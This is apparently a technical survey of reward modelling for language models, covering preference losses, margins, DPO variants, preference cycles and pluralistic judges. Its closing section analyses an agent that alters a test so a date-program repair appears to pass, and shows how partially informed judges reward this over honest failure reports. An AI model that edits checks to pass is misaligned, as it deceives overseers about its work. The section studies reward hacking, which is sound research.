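When an agent can restart from the middle of a trajectory and a checker can grade the result, outcome labels can also produce step labels. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best. In a deterministic task, the advantages along a complete trajectory add up to its return minus the value of the starting state, which is the same for every attempt. An engineer can estimate a step's advantage by having the policy finish the task many times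 from just before and just after the step, then comparing the success rates.

The third condition is the hardest to meet with language-model agents. In the town example, different journeys pass through the same place, so evidence from one applies to another. If an agent's state is its entire transcript, two sessions that differ in their first command never reach the same state again, so covering the states means covering whole transcripts. Under the theorem, the data needed with outcome labels is still within a polynomial factor of the data needed with step labels, but both amounts could be impossibly large.

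## Scoring whole texts and the use of margins, 2019–2026

If the state includes every word so far, two chatbot replies that differ in their first word never share a state again. From 2019 onwards, researchers who trained language models on human preferences mostly gave the whole reply a single score rather than rewarding individual words.

### One number at the end of the text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it, so the last token's hidden state can carry information about the entire text. Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model plus one small layer that turns this last hidden state into a single number. The model takes the prompt and reply together as input, and engineers train it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry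 loss.

A score for a whole text can handle cases like the invoice example, where a step's value depends on what came before, but it can't show which part of the text was bad.

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) had people pick the best of four continuations of a text. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had people compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts instead, and trained a policy on the score learned from these comparisons. People preferred the policy's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written. For InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt.

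A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. InstructGPT's developers found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled these pairs into the rest of the data, because each answer was then used in eight separate updates. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

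Another option is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. The developers of the Starling chatbots used this model. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the most likely order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. With only two answers, the Plackett–Luce model becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

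Some reward models give a score for every token. Karl Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained one on solutions to school maths problems, to predict after each token whether the final answer would be right. But every token in a solution had the same label, so the labels didn't show which line of a failed solution contained the mistake.

### Samples in place of a search

A score that doesn't split into parts rules out loss-augmented inference, the exact search that structured SVMs used to find the worst margin violation. Even the sentences one edit away from a given sentence are too many to check. In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) count about (2m + 1)v of them for a sentence of m words, where v is the vocabulary size. A ten-word sentence with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 630,000 such neighbours.

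Norouzi and colleagues instead trained the model on randomly sampled altered versions of the correct sentence, where a version d edits away is drawn with probability proportional to exp(−d/τ). The parameter τ controls how much the samples differ from the correct sentence. In speech recognition and translation, this worked better than training on the correct sentences alone, although with the best settings the model was rarely trained on an unaltered correct sentence.

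Preference training also relies on samples, but a language model produces them and a judge labels them. The worse answer in a pair is usually one that a model happened to produce and the judge liked less. This helps the reward model learn about mistakes that language models actually make. But the loss contains no term for an answer that nobody sampled, so nothing in the data keeps its score low.

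Suppose a certain kind of bad answer turns up once in a million samples and the reward model overrates it. In a dataset of 100,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that it never appears. The usual policy training maximises the score minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and this problem has a known solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the bad answer outscores everything else by 3 and β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of exp(30), about ten trillion, and the policy gives almost no other answer. Real training runs stop well short of this solution, but they move towards it. A cutting-plane algorithm with exact search would have found the bad answer before training ended.

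A partial substitute is to pick harder negatives from the answers already in the dataset. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) pairs the best answer to each prompt with one of the others for training. It draws the other answer at random, with a probability that grows as exp(r), where r is an estimate of that answer's true reward. If two worse answers are otherwise equally likely and have rewards of 2 and 0, it draws the first 88% of the time. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers was 89% wider than with other methods, while the quality of the answers was about the same.

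Sampling by exp(r) resembles loss-augmented inference, but it favours answers that really are almost as good as the best one, so it rarely selects a terrible but overrated answer. A wider gap between two answers' scores is not always better, because in the Bradley–Terry model the gap also determines the probability that one is preferred to the other.

### Adding a margin to the logistic loss

To make the Bradley–Terry loss ask for a lead of m, engineers subtract m from the score gap Δ = r(better) − r(worse):

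loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

When the score gap is 1, raising the margin m from 0 to 1 increases the loss from 0.31 to 0.69 and the size of its gradient with respect to the gap from 0.27 to 0.50. Unlike the hinge loss, this loss stays above zero even when the gap reaches the margin.

The cost is that the scores overstate how strong a preference is. Suppose judges prefer A to B 80% of the time. Without a margin, the best-fitting gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the logistic function turns this back into 80%. With a margin of 1, the average loss is

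−0.8 log σ(Δ − 1) − 0.2 log σ(−Δ − 1)

which is lowest at a gap of about 2.15. That reads as a preference of 90%. With a margin of 3 the gap is 4.10, or 98%. If judges split evenly, the best gap is still zero.

This matters if someone reads the gap as a probability, and in policy training, where a wider gap has the same effect as a weaker penalty on drift. It doesn't affect best-of-N selection between these two answers, because A still comes first.

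Meta used this loss for the reward models behind Llama 2 (2023). Annotators marked how much better the chosen answer was, and Meta tried two sets of margins.

| Annotator's mark | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 0 | 0 |

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two answers were clearly different. Those are probably the pairs the model was most likely to get right without the margin. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the gains had diminished with scale.

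*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Zhilin Wang and colleagues, also uses strength of preference, but as a weight. It multiplies each pair's loss by the margin, so a pair with a margin of 3 counts three times. If all the labels for a pair have the same weight, the best-fitting score gap for an 80% preference is still 1.39. Chittepu and colleagues note that this weighting also performed better than Llama 2's version.

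### Scores inside the policy: DPO, SLiC and SimPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

so any policy implies a score for every answer. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Writing y⁺ for the better answer and y⁻ for the worse, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

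loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

and minimising it trains the policy directly. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse gives a gap of only 0.14, which reads as a 53% preference. A preference of 80% requires the ratio of the two probabilities to change by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. This is less drastic than it sounds, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens. Spread over 200 tokens, a factor of a million is about 7% per token.

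DPO's implicit score is again a sum over steps, with one term per token, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. But each term depends on the prompt and all the earlier tokens, so the sum can express much more than a sum of step rewards based only on the current observation and action.

Preference datasets often have just one label per pair, which makes the preference look like 100%. No finite reward gap fits that exactly, so DPO keeps widening the gap and can overfit. Rho (2025) explains in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) was a response to this problem. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls every pair towards the same gap, equal to 0.5 on DPO's scale, and penalises gaps that are larger or smaller.

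SLiC (2023) applies a hinge loss with a fixed margin to the log-probabilities of the two answers. SimPO (2024) drops the starting model from the score, divides by length and adds a margin γ:

loss = −log σ((β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens. The division can change the ranking. A 100-token answer that averages −0.5 per token has a total log-probability of −50, while a 200-token answer that averages −0.4 has a total of −80. The total favours the short answer and the average favours the long one.

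Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, compared SLiC, DPO and SimPO on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, SLiC won 22.9% of its comparisons, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%. The 90% intervals extend roughly two points either way, so the results don't show that SimPO is better than DPO. Even a clear lead would not show that the margin caused it, since SimPO also changes two other things.

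Yang and colleagues also point out that DPO has a hidden margin, which can be negative. The policy only has to favour the better answer more than the starting model did. If the starting model is 20 times as likely to give the worse answer and training reduces this to 2.7 times, the implicit score ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still gives the worse answer more often. They conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model pursue different objectives in such cases. This seems overstated, because both have the same best policy given unlimited data from Bradley–Terry judges. The problem comes from the penalty on drift, which both methods include.

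### Margins that vary from pair to pair

Ratings are a shaky source of margins because people use rating scales inconsistently. Chittepu and colleagues ask for a comparison of comparisons instead. An annotator looks at two preference pairs, which may come from different prompts, and says in which one the better answer wins more clearly. The score gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

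loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

If the current gaps are 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.3), or 0.55. An optimiser could also lower this loss by reversing the policy's preference in the weaker pair, so the method, DPO-PoP, treats Δ_weak as a constant in each update. It also keeps the margin between 0 and 10 and computes it from a slowly changing copy of the policy, because training was unstable otherwise.

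The researchers tested it with Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers that language models had rated. They used two methods to build about 120,000 comparisons between preferences from these ratings. One method paired preferences at random, and the other made each preference the stronger one in the same number of pairs. A separate reward model judged the trained models' answers.

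| Margin | Accuracy on new pairs | Wins against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 71.2% | – |
| 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Difference in ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| DPO-PoP, equal turns | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The version that was by far the most accurate at ranking new pairs did not write the best answers. Chittepu and colleagues think it learned weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones, and its accuracy was lower on pairs with large differences in rating. Accuracy alone may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a reward model.

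The labels in this experiment contained no mistakes beyond those in the ratings. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences instead. DPO-PoP with random pairs then won 65% of comparisons against plain DPO, while margins from ratings won 58%. However, DPO-PoP with random pairs was no more accurate than plain DPO at ranking new pairs.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, give larger margins to pairs that are hard to tell apart. They start with a cost for each combination of a better answer i and a worse answer j in a training batch:

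C = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − σ(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 and a score gap of 0.2 have a cost of 0.68, while two with a similarity of 0.3 and a gap of 3 have a cost of 0.17. The method then matches the batch's better answers with its worse ones using optimal transport, which finds the way to match two collections that has the lowest total cost. A better answer's margin is the sum of its costs, each weighted by how much of that answer the matching assigns to the corresponding worse answer.

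The margin for one pair therefore depends on answers to other prompts. This is odd for a Bradley–Terry model, whose loss does not constrain score differences between prompts. A simpler version that adds up the costs did almost as well and also beat the ordinary loss, so optimal transport accounts for only part of the gain.

Li and colleagues used adaptive margins to train a small model, Gemma 2B, on 40,000 pairs. It reached 73.8% accuracy on new pairs from the same source, compared with 68.8% for the ordinary loss and 69.6% for a fixed margin of 1. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the averages were 74.1 for adaptive margins, 64.5 for the ordinary loss and 66.1 for the fixed margin. Li and colleagues took the results for the other methods from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. The advantage was absent in a larger comparison on RewardBench,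 where their 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Skywork preference data scored 92.1 and the Skywork team's own model of that size scored 92.5. Training the Skywork model further with adaptive margins raised its score to 94.4.

Rho also strengthens the signal from hard pairs and weakens it for easy ones, using a separate reward model to tell them apart. This is close to the opposite of Llama 2 and DPO-PoP, which set the largest margins for the clearest preferences. Both approaches can help, but a small gap between two scores may occur because the model hasn't yet learned a real difference or because people disagree. If people disagree, a larger margin does harm by exaggerating the preference. For example, a margin of 1 leads the model to estimate a 60% preference as 68%.

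### The argument that margins are necessary

In the work described so far, a margin is an optional improvement. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that preference training has no useful guarantee without one. The quantity that matters to them is the ranking error, the share of pairs in the wrong order. It stays flat until a pair swaps places and then jumps, so an optimiser can't follow it, and training minimises a smooth loss instead. They look for a guarantee of the form

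excess ranking error ≤ Γ(excess loss)

where "excess" means the amount above the best that any available scoring function achieves. (The full statement has correction terms, which are zero in the example below.) A useful Γ shrinks to zero along with the excess loss. The negative result assumes three things about the set of available functions.

1. For any pair, at least one function in the set puts the two answers in the right order.
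2. The set contains the function that gives every answer a score of zero.
3. The set is equicontinuous. However small a number ε someone chooses, there is a prompt with two different answers whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in the set.

The third condition is weaker than what mathematicians usually mean by equicontinuity. Pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as "It opens at nine" and "It opens at 9", are the obvious candidates for meeting it. Mohri and Zhong prove that Γ is at least 1 everywhere under these conditions. A ranking error can't exceed 1, so the guarantee places no limit on it.

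The proof needs only one pair. Suppose the data consist of two near-synonymous answers, one of which judges always prefer, and no available function can separate them by more than 0.01. The lowest possible loss is then −log σ(0.01), or 0.688. The function that scores everything zero has a loss of 0.693, so its excess loss is just 0.005. But it leaves the answers tied, which counts as the wrong order under the proof's rule for ties, so its ranking error is 1. Closer and closer synonyms bring the excess loss down towards zero while the error stays at 1. (The tie isn't essential. A function that puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.01 has an excess loss of only 0.01.)

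This couldn't happen if every function had to separate the scores of every pair by at least γ. For β = 1, the excess ranking error would then be at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ. But a neural network can rarely meet this requirement. If it scores A higher for one prompt and B higher for another, and the first prompt can change smoothly into the second, the difference between the scores must be zero somewhere in between.

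Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin into the loss. A pair in the wrong order has a gap of zero or less, so its loss is at least log(1 + e^γ). It follows that

ranking error ≤ average loss / log(1 + e^γ)

With a margin of 1 the divisor is 1.31, and an average loss of 0.2 guarantees that at most 15% of pairs are in the wrong order. Their main bound has the same divisor but uses excess loss:

excess ranking error ≤ excess loss / log(1 + e^γ) + A_γ

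The extra term A_γ accounts for margins that the available functions can't reach. For a single pair that some function ranks correctly, A_γ equals the lowest achievable loss divided by log(1 + e^γ).

### How far the worst case reaches

The negative result uses one artificial dataset to rule out a guarantee that holds for every dataset. It doesn't show that ordinary training fails on real data, where most pairs are not near-synonyms. Ordinary training would probably succeed even on the pair in the proof. When two scores are tied, the loss pushes the gap towards the preferred answer with a gradient of magnitude 0.5, so even a tiny step puts the pair in the right order.

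The abstract of *Mind the Gap* makes a stronger claim than the theorem, that a loss of zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This is wrong for the logistic loss itself. Without a margin, every misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so at most 29% of pairs can be misranked when the average loss is 0.2, and none can be when it is zero. The theorem applies to excess loss, which can be tiny when even the best available function has a high loss.

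The margin in the loss does not help in this example either. With γ = 1, the best achievable loss on the near-synonyms is 1.306. Dividing this by 1.313 gives A_γ = 0.994, so the new bound also allows almost any ranking error. The same calculation without a margin gives 0.993.

The third assumption is also less natural than it looks. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so some pair must be the hardest to separate, and ε can't shrink below the gap that the functions can reach on that pair. The assumption also fails if training can scale scores up without limit. Mohri and Zhong themselves use such scaling to show that, on a finite dataset with consistent labels that the model can fit, driving the ordinary DPO loss to zero ranks every pair correctly, even without a margin. The practical lesson is narrower than their conclusion, namely that a loss close to the best achievable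 is weak evidence about pairs whose scores are almost equal.

### Margins scaled by difference in meaning

A fixed margin demands the same gap between synonyms as between a good answer and nonsense. Mohri and Zhong propose a variant of DPO, SA-DPO, that scales the margin by the distance between the two answers:

loss = −log σ(Δ − τd)

In the main experiments, d is one minus the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. With τ = 3.4, a pair at a distance of 0.02 has a margin of 0.07, and a pair at 0.5 has a margin of 1.7. The idea comes from structured SVMs, where the margin grew with the error of the wrong output. In SA-DPO, it grows with the difference between the answers, whether or not that difference matters. The accompanying theorem also covers a weighted version of this loss, but SA-DPO uses the unweighted one.

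The first experiment used 100 pairs of nearly identical answers. Plain DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO with 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute the difference to DPO enforcing a margin on synonyms, but plain DPO has no margin, and at any given gap SA-DPO pushes the two answers apart at least as hard. SA-DPO was supposed to separate synonyms less, but its final gap was about 6.32, almost four times DPO's gap of about 1.70.

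A second experiment examined models that can't produce large gaps. If the largest possible gap is 1 and the margin is 2, the logistic loss can't give a bound on ranking error below 0.62, even for a model that ranks everything correctly. With a cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u)³, the limit is 0.30, because the penalty for a misranked pair grows much faster. When models were trained on human comparisons of chatbot replies with a margin of 1, final accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic loss. People disagree about many such replies, so 99.7% probably reflects how well the model fitted its training pairs.

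The tests on ordinary preference data are more informative. The figures are the shares of UltraFeedback test pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters).

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar answers | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

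Plain DPO ranked most pairs correctly without any margin, far from the theorem's worst case. Scaled margins brought a small gain overall and a larger one on the most similar answers. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, and an average margin equal to SimPO's 0.7, SA-DPO led SimPO by 1.1 points on distinct answers and 1.3 on similar ones. SA-DPO's answers also beat plain DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons, but that test had 200 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 65%.

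Mohri and Zhong shrink the margin for similar answers, while Li and colleagues enlarge it, and both report better results than with a fixed margin. They used different models, data and baselines, so the experiments don't settle which is right. The answer may depend on what similarity means for the task. Two chatbot replies with nearly the same wording are usually about equally good, but two repairs to the date program can differ by a single character, with one giving February 29 days in a leap year and the other 28. For code, Mohri and Zhong suggest measuring distance by the number of edits, so that small syntax errors are penalized less than wholesale invention. That would give these two repairs almost no margin, although only one passes the test.

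## When no single score fits the comparisons, 2023–2026

A reward model trained on preference pairs usually gives each trajectory one number, whatever margin an engineer chooses. Sometimes no set of numbers can reproduce the judges' choices. In other cases the numbers fit the choices well, but the judges didn't see enough to choose correctly.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database, and three attempts succeed. One is the fastest, one is the safest because it makes backups along the way, and one is the cheapest because it uses the fewest paid services. Three judges rank them.

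| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fastest | Safest | Cheapest |
| 2 | Safest | Cheapest | Fastest |
| 3 | Cheapest | Fastest | Safest |

The fastest attempt beats the safest by two votes to one, the safest beats the cheapest by two to one, and the cheapest beats the fastest by two to one. The majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle, even though each judge is consistent.

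The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict the right total number of votes for each trajectory. Here each trajectory received three of the six votes in its two contests, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split in every contest, while the real splits are 67% to 33%. Adding more judges wouldn't help if the three rankings stayed equally common.

The scores also depend on which pairs the judges compared. Without any comparisons between the fastest and the cheapest attempts, the fitted scores would be 1.39 for the fastest, 0.69 for the safest and 0 for the cheapest. These scores would predict that 80% of judges prefer the fastest to the cheapest, when only 33% do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that reward models in general have this weakness, and that a model that reads both outputs and predicts the winner largely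 avoids it.

A single score can rank trajectories wrongly even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example in which, with one choice of numbers, 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but if 100 judges vote on each pair, B gets 128 votes in total and A gets only 120, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

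### How often real comparisons cycle

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of a preference cycle, which approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. For example, if each of 100 separate groups of three responses independently has a 1% chance of forming a cycle, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. However, one cycle among 300 responses does little harm unless it involves the best ones.

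A better measure is how much predictive accuracy is lost by using a single score. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* examines 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two chatbots. It splits the log-odds for pairs of chatbots into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, compared with the roughly 2.5% that sampling noise alone would have produced. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but after a rough correction for noise, a single score loses only about 0.0013 bits per vote. In the database example the loss is 0.08 bits, about sixty times as much. The votes also pool many prompts and people, so they provide little evidence about cycles among individual answers.

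Language-model judges produce cycles too. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers to questions, the violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Such counts are rather crude because they ignore how strong each preference is. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example of a judge that is certain A beats B and B beats C. A 49% chance of preferring A to C then counts as a violation just as a 0% chance does, although 49% could easily be a near-tie.

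### A policy that no rival beats

In a cycle there is no best trajectory to train towards. Munos and colleagues instead look for the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent:

π* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)]

P is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers an output from π to one from π′, as estimated by a model that reads both. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two competing policies could win more often by changing. A policy that always produces the fastest attempt wins only a third of its contests with one that always produces the cheapest. A policy that picks each of the three attempts a third of the time wins half its contests against any opponent, like a player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors.

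A small change in the panel can determine which attempt a score-maximising policy always chooses, but it barely changes the Nash policy. If 34% of judges share the first judge's ranking and 33% share each of the others, the fastest attempt gets slightly more votes in total, so a policy trained only to maximise the fitted score would always choose it. The Nash policy would choose the fastest 34% of the time, the safest 32% and the cheapest 34%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash solution represents a divided population better. This is less convincing for an agent that acts on someone's behalf, because a customer who wants backups would get them by chance about one time in three, when it would be better to ask what the customer wants.

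Munos and colleagues look for the equilibrium by training a policy to win against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that the method converges when the policy's probabilities can be stored in a table, and they also test it with neural networks on text summarization. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence for a simpler method in which the policy plays against itself. Its analysis also reveals a possible stability problem, which the paper addresses with a modified update. The objective is not limited to short texts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a game in which two policies each propose a trajectory to the user.

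### Arrows instead of numbers

A model that reads outputs in pairs becomes expensive as the number of candidates grows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by reading each output once and giving it a list of numbers. With two numbers per output, the list is an arrow with a length L and an angle θ, and the log-odds that A beats B are

s(A, B) = L_A L_B sin(θ_B − θ_A)

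Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. If the fastest, safest and cheapest attempts have arrows of length 0.89 at 0°, 120° and 240°, each beats the next with a probability of 67%, which reproduces the cycle. Longer lists of numbers add more planes, each with its own arrows.

Zhang and colleagues tested this general preference model on cycles of three rated chatbot answers. They built each cycle by using a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, for each comparison. The model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. No single score could have exceeded 67%, because any ordering of three items gets at least one comparison in a cycle wrong. The experiment confirms that the model can represent cycles, but it did not measure how often people's preferences contain them.

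The arrows have trouble with a fourth attempt that is better than all three. In one plane, an arrow beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the arrows in a cycle never fit within half a turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that extra planes solve this for some cycles, but that no fixed number is enough for all of them. Their hybrid model adds back an ordinary score:

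s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains that the cyclic part of a model doesn't have to create a cycle. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the cyclic part adds c to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The log-odds of A over C are then 2 − c. With c = 0.5, A still beats C, and only the strength of the preferences changes. The majority preferences form a cycle only if c exceeds 2.

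### Where the gains come from

Both models beat Bradley–Terry on ordinary benchmarks, but neither paper measures how much of the improvement comes from real cycles rather than noise or a more flexible model. Several details suggest that cycles contribute little.

Zhang and colleagues reported that the general preference model beat a Bradley–Terry model by 7.4 percentage points on RewardBench when both were trained from the small model Gemma-2B. Huang and colleagues' own Bradley–Terry model, also trained from Gemma-2B, scored 79.8% instead of 74.9%, and the lead shrank to 1.2 points. Most of the original gain therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline.

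On the harder RewardBench 2, the hybrid model scored 57.6% with Gemma-2B, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best general preference model. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for Bradley–Terry. Most of this benchmark involves picking the right answer from four, so there are hardly any cycles to predict. The differences are also close in size to the variation between versions of the hybrid model. In one configuration, removing a component meant to improve performance raised the average by 0.6 points.

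The cyclic part isn't purely cyclic, either. In theory its arrows should average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Some answers therefore had an advantage over a typical opponent, which is what an ordinary score measures. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may contain some transitive signal.

One of the best schedules they used to train chatbots on the hybrid score left out the cyclic part in the first of three rounds, then gradually added it. With Llama as the preference model, this schedule had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.6% for both constant weights and Bradley–Terry, and 38.7% for starting with only the cyclic part. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the general preference model usually made answers longer, and Bradley–Terry had the higher length-adjusted win rate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

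### The case for keeping one score

A model that gives each trajectory a single score needs to read each one only once, can rank any number of candidates, and can supply the training reward directly. To select one trajectory, a pairwise model could choose the one with the highest average win rate against the others, but that average is itself a single score, and it can change whenever someone adds a candidate. Lambert considers the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation that often works well, and the Arena votes support this, since using a single score did little harm there.

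*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps the single score and deals with cycles in the data. Its pipeline looks for groups of contradictory labels on similar prompts and answers, and corrects or down-weights the labels that conflict with a reward model checked against human-verified examples. This makes sense if the contradictions are mistakes, but in the database example nobody made one, and changing one label to break the loop would favour one judge's priorities over the others'.

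### What a pooled score averages

Pooling judges can hide a disagreement even when no cycle appears. Suppose 70% of judges want speed and score the fastest attempt 2 points above the safest, while the other 30% fear losing data and score the fastest 6 points below the safest. A judge from the larger group picks the fastest 88% of the time, and one from the smaller group almost never does. Together they pick it 62% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.48 points above the safest. But the judges' own gaps average −0.4, which favours the safest. The model averages choices, so strong preferences count for barely more than moderate ones. Averaging the gaps would not necessarily be fairer, since a point may not mean the same thing to two people.

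*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that binary comparisons are not enough to recover the groups from the data if each judge answers only a limited number of questions, even with infinitely many judges. Rankings of three or more responses are enough, even if they are incomplete.

In the simplest case, each judge makes one comparison. Suppose half the judges in one population rank three attempts in the order fastest, safest, cheapest, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second population, half rank them safest, fastest, cheapest, and the rest in reverse. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, as it would if all the judges flipped coins. But the safest attempt is everyone's second choice in the first population, while the fastest is everyone's second choice in the second. Asking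 each judge to rank all three attempts reveals this difference.

Chidambaram and colleagues also adapt DPO to several hidden types of judge. The method alternates between estimating each judge's type and training a separate language model for each type. They then combine the models into one policy that minimises the largest regret of any type, where regret is how far the policy falls short of that type's favourite. In the 70/30 example, always choosing the fastest attempt gives the smaller group a regret of 6 points, and always choosing the safest gives the larger group a regret of 2. Choosing the fastest a quarter of the time and the safest otherwise gives both groups a regret of 1.5. The calculation does not depend on the sizes of the groups, which protects minorities but could also give a few careless judges as much influence as everyone else.

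Comparisons made by one language model instead of people can also be too inconsistent for a single score to fit. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare 50 items on each of four tasks, using several wordings and presenting the items in both orders. In moral dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Even with the wording and order held fixed, the choices on every task were more inconsistent than any single score with random noise would produce.

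A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better. The effective number of orderings ranged from 1 to nearly 5, although tests on synthetic data showed that the method becomes less reliable at five. These orderings may not represent different values, since OLMo 3 7B needed almost five for questions about the populations of US cities, which have right answers. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to essentially one ordering, so it doesn't explain the inconsistencies there. Chawla and colleagues also assume that each ordering follows a noisy Bradley–Terry model. Two exactly opposite orderings with equal weight would look the same as coin-flipping.

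### When the record hides the edit

An even split between judges can mean that two trajectories are equally good or that the difference is hard to notice. Response times may help to tell these apart, but they can't reveal anything the judge had no chance to see. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice, by contrast, carried almost no information about the size of the difference.

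Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge who sees part of what happened, guesses the rest and compares expected returns. If G is the true return and B is the judge's belief about which trajectory lies behind an observation, the judge acts as if the return were

G_obs(trajectory) = Σ B(possible trajectory | what the judge saw) × G(possible trajectory)

Suppose a judge of the date-program repairs sees only the last line of test output and believes that 90% of passing runs are honest repairs.

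| Attempt | True return | Judge sees | Return the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 1 | Test passes | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Altered test | −3 | Test passes | 0.6 |
| No repair, failure reported | 0 | Test fails | 0 |

The judge can't tell the first two attempts apart, and 65% of the time it prefers the attempt that altered the test to the one that honestly reported failure. With the full record, it would do so 5% of the time. Even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model would only learn the numbers in the last column. A Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly, so a test for cycles would find none. Letting the reward model read the complete trajectory doesn't help if its labels come from judges who saw only the last line, because it then learns that editing the test makes no difference.

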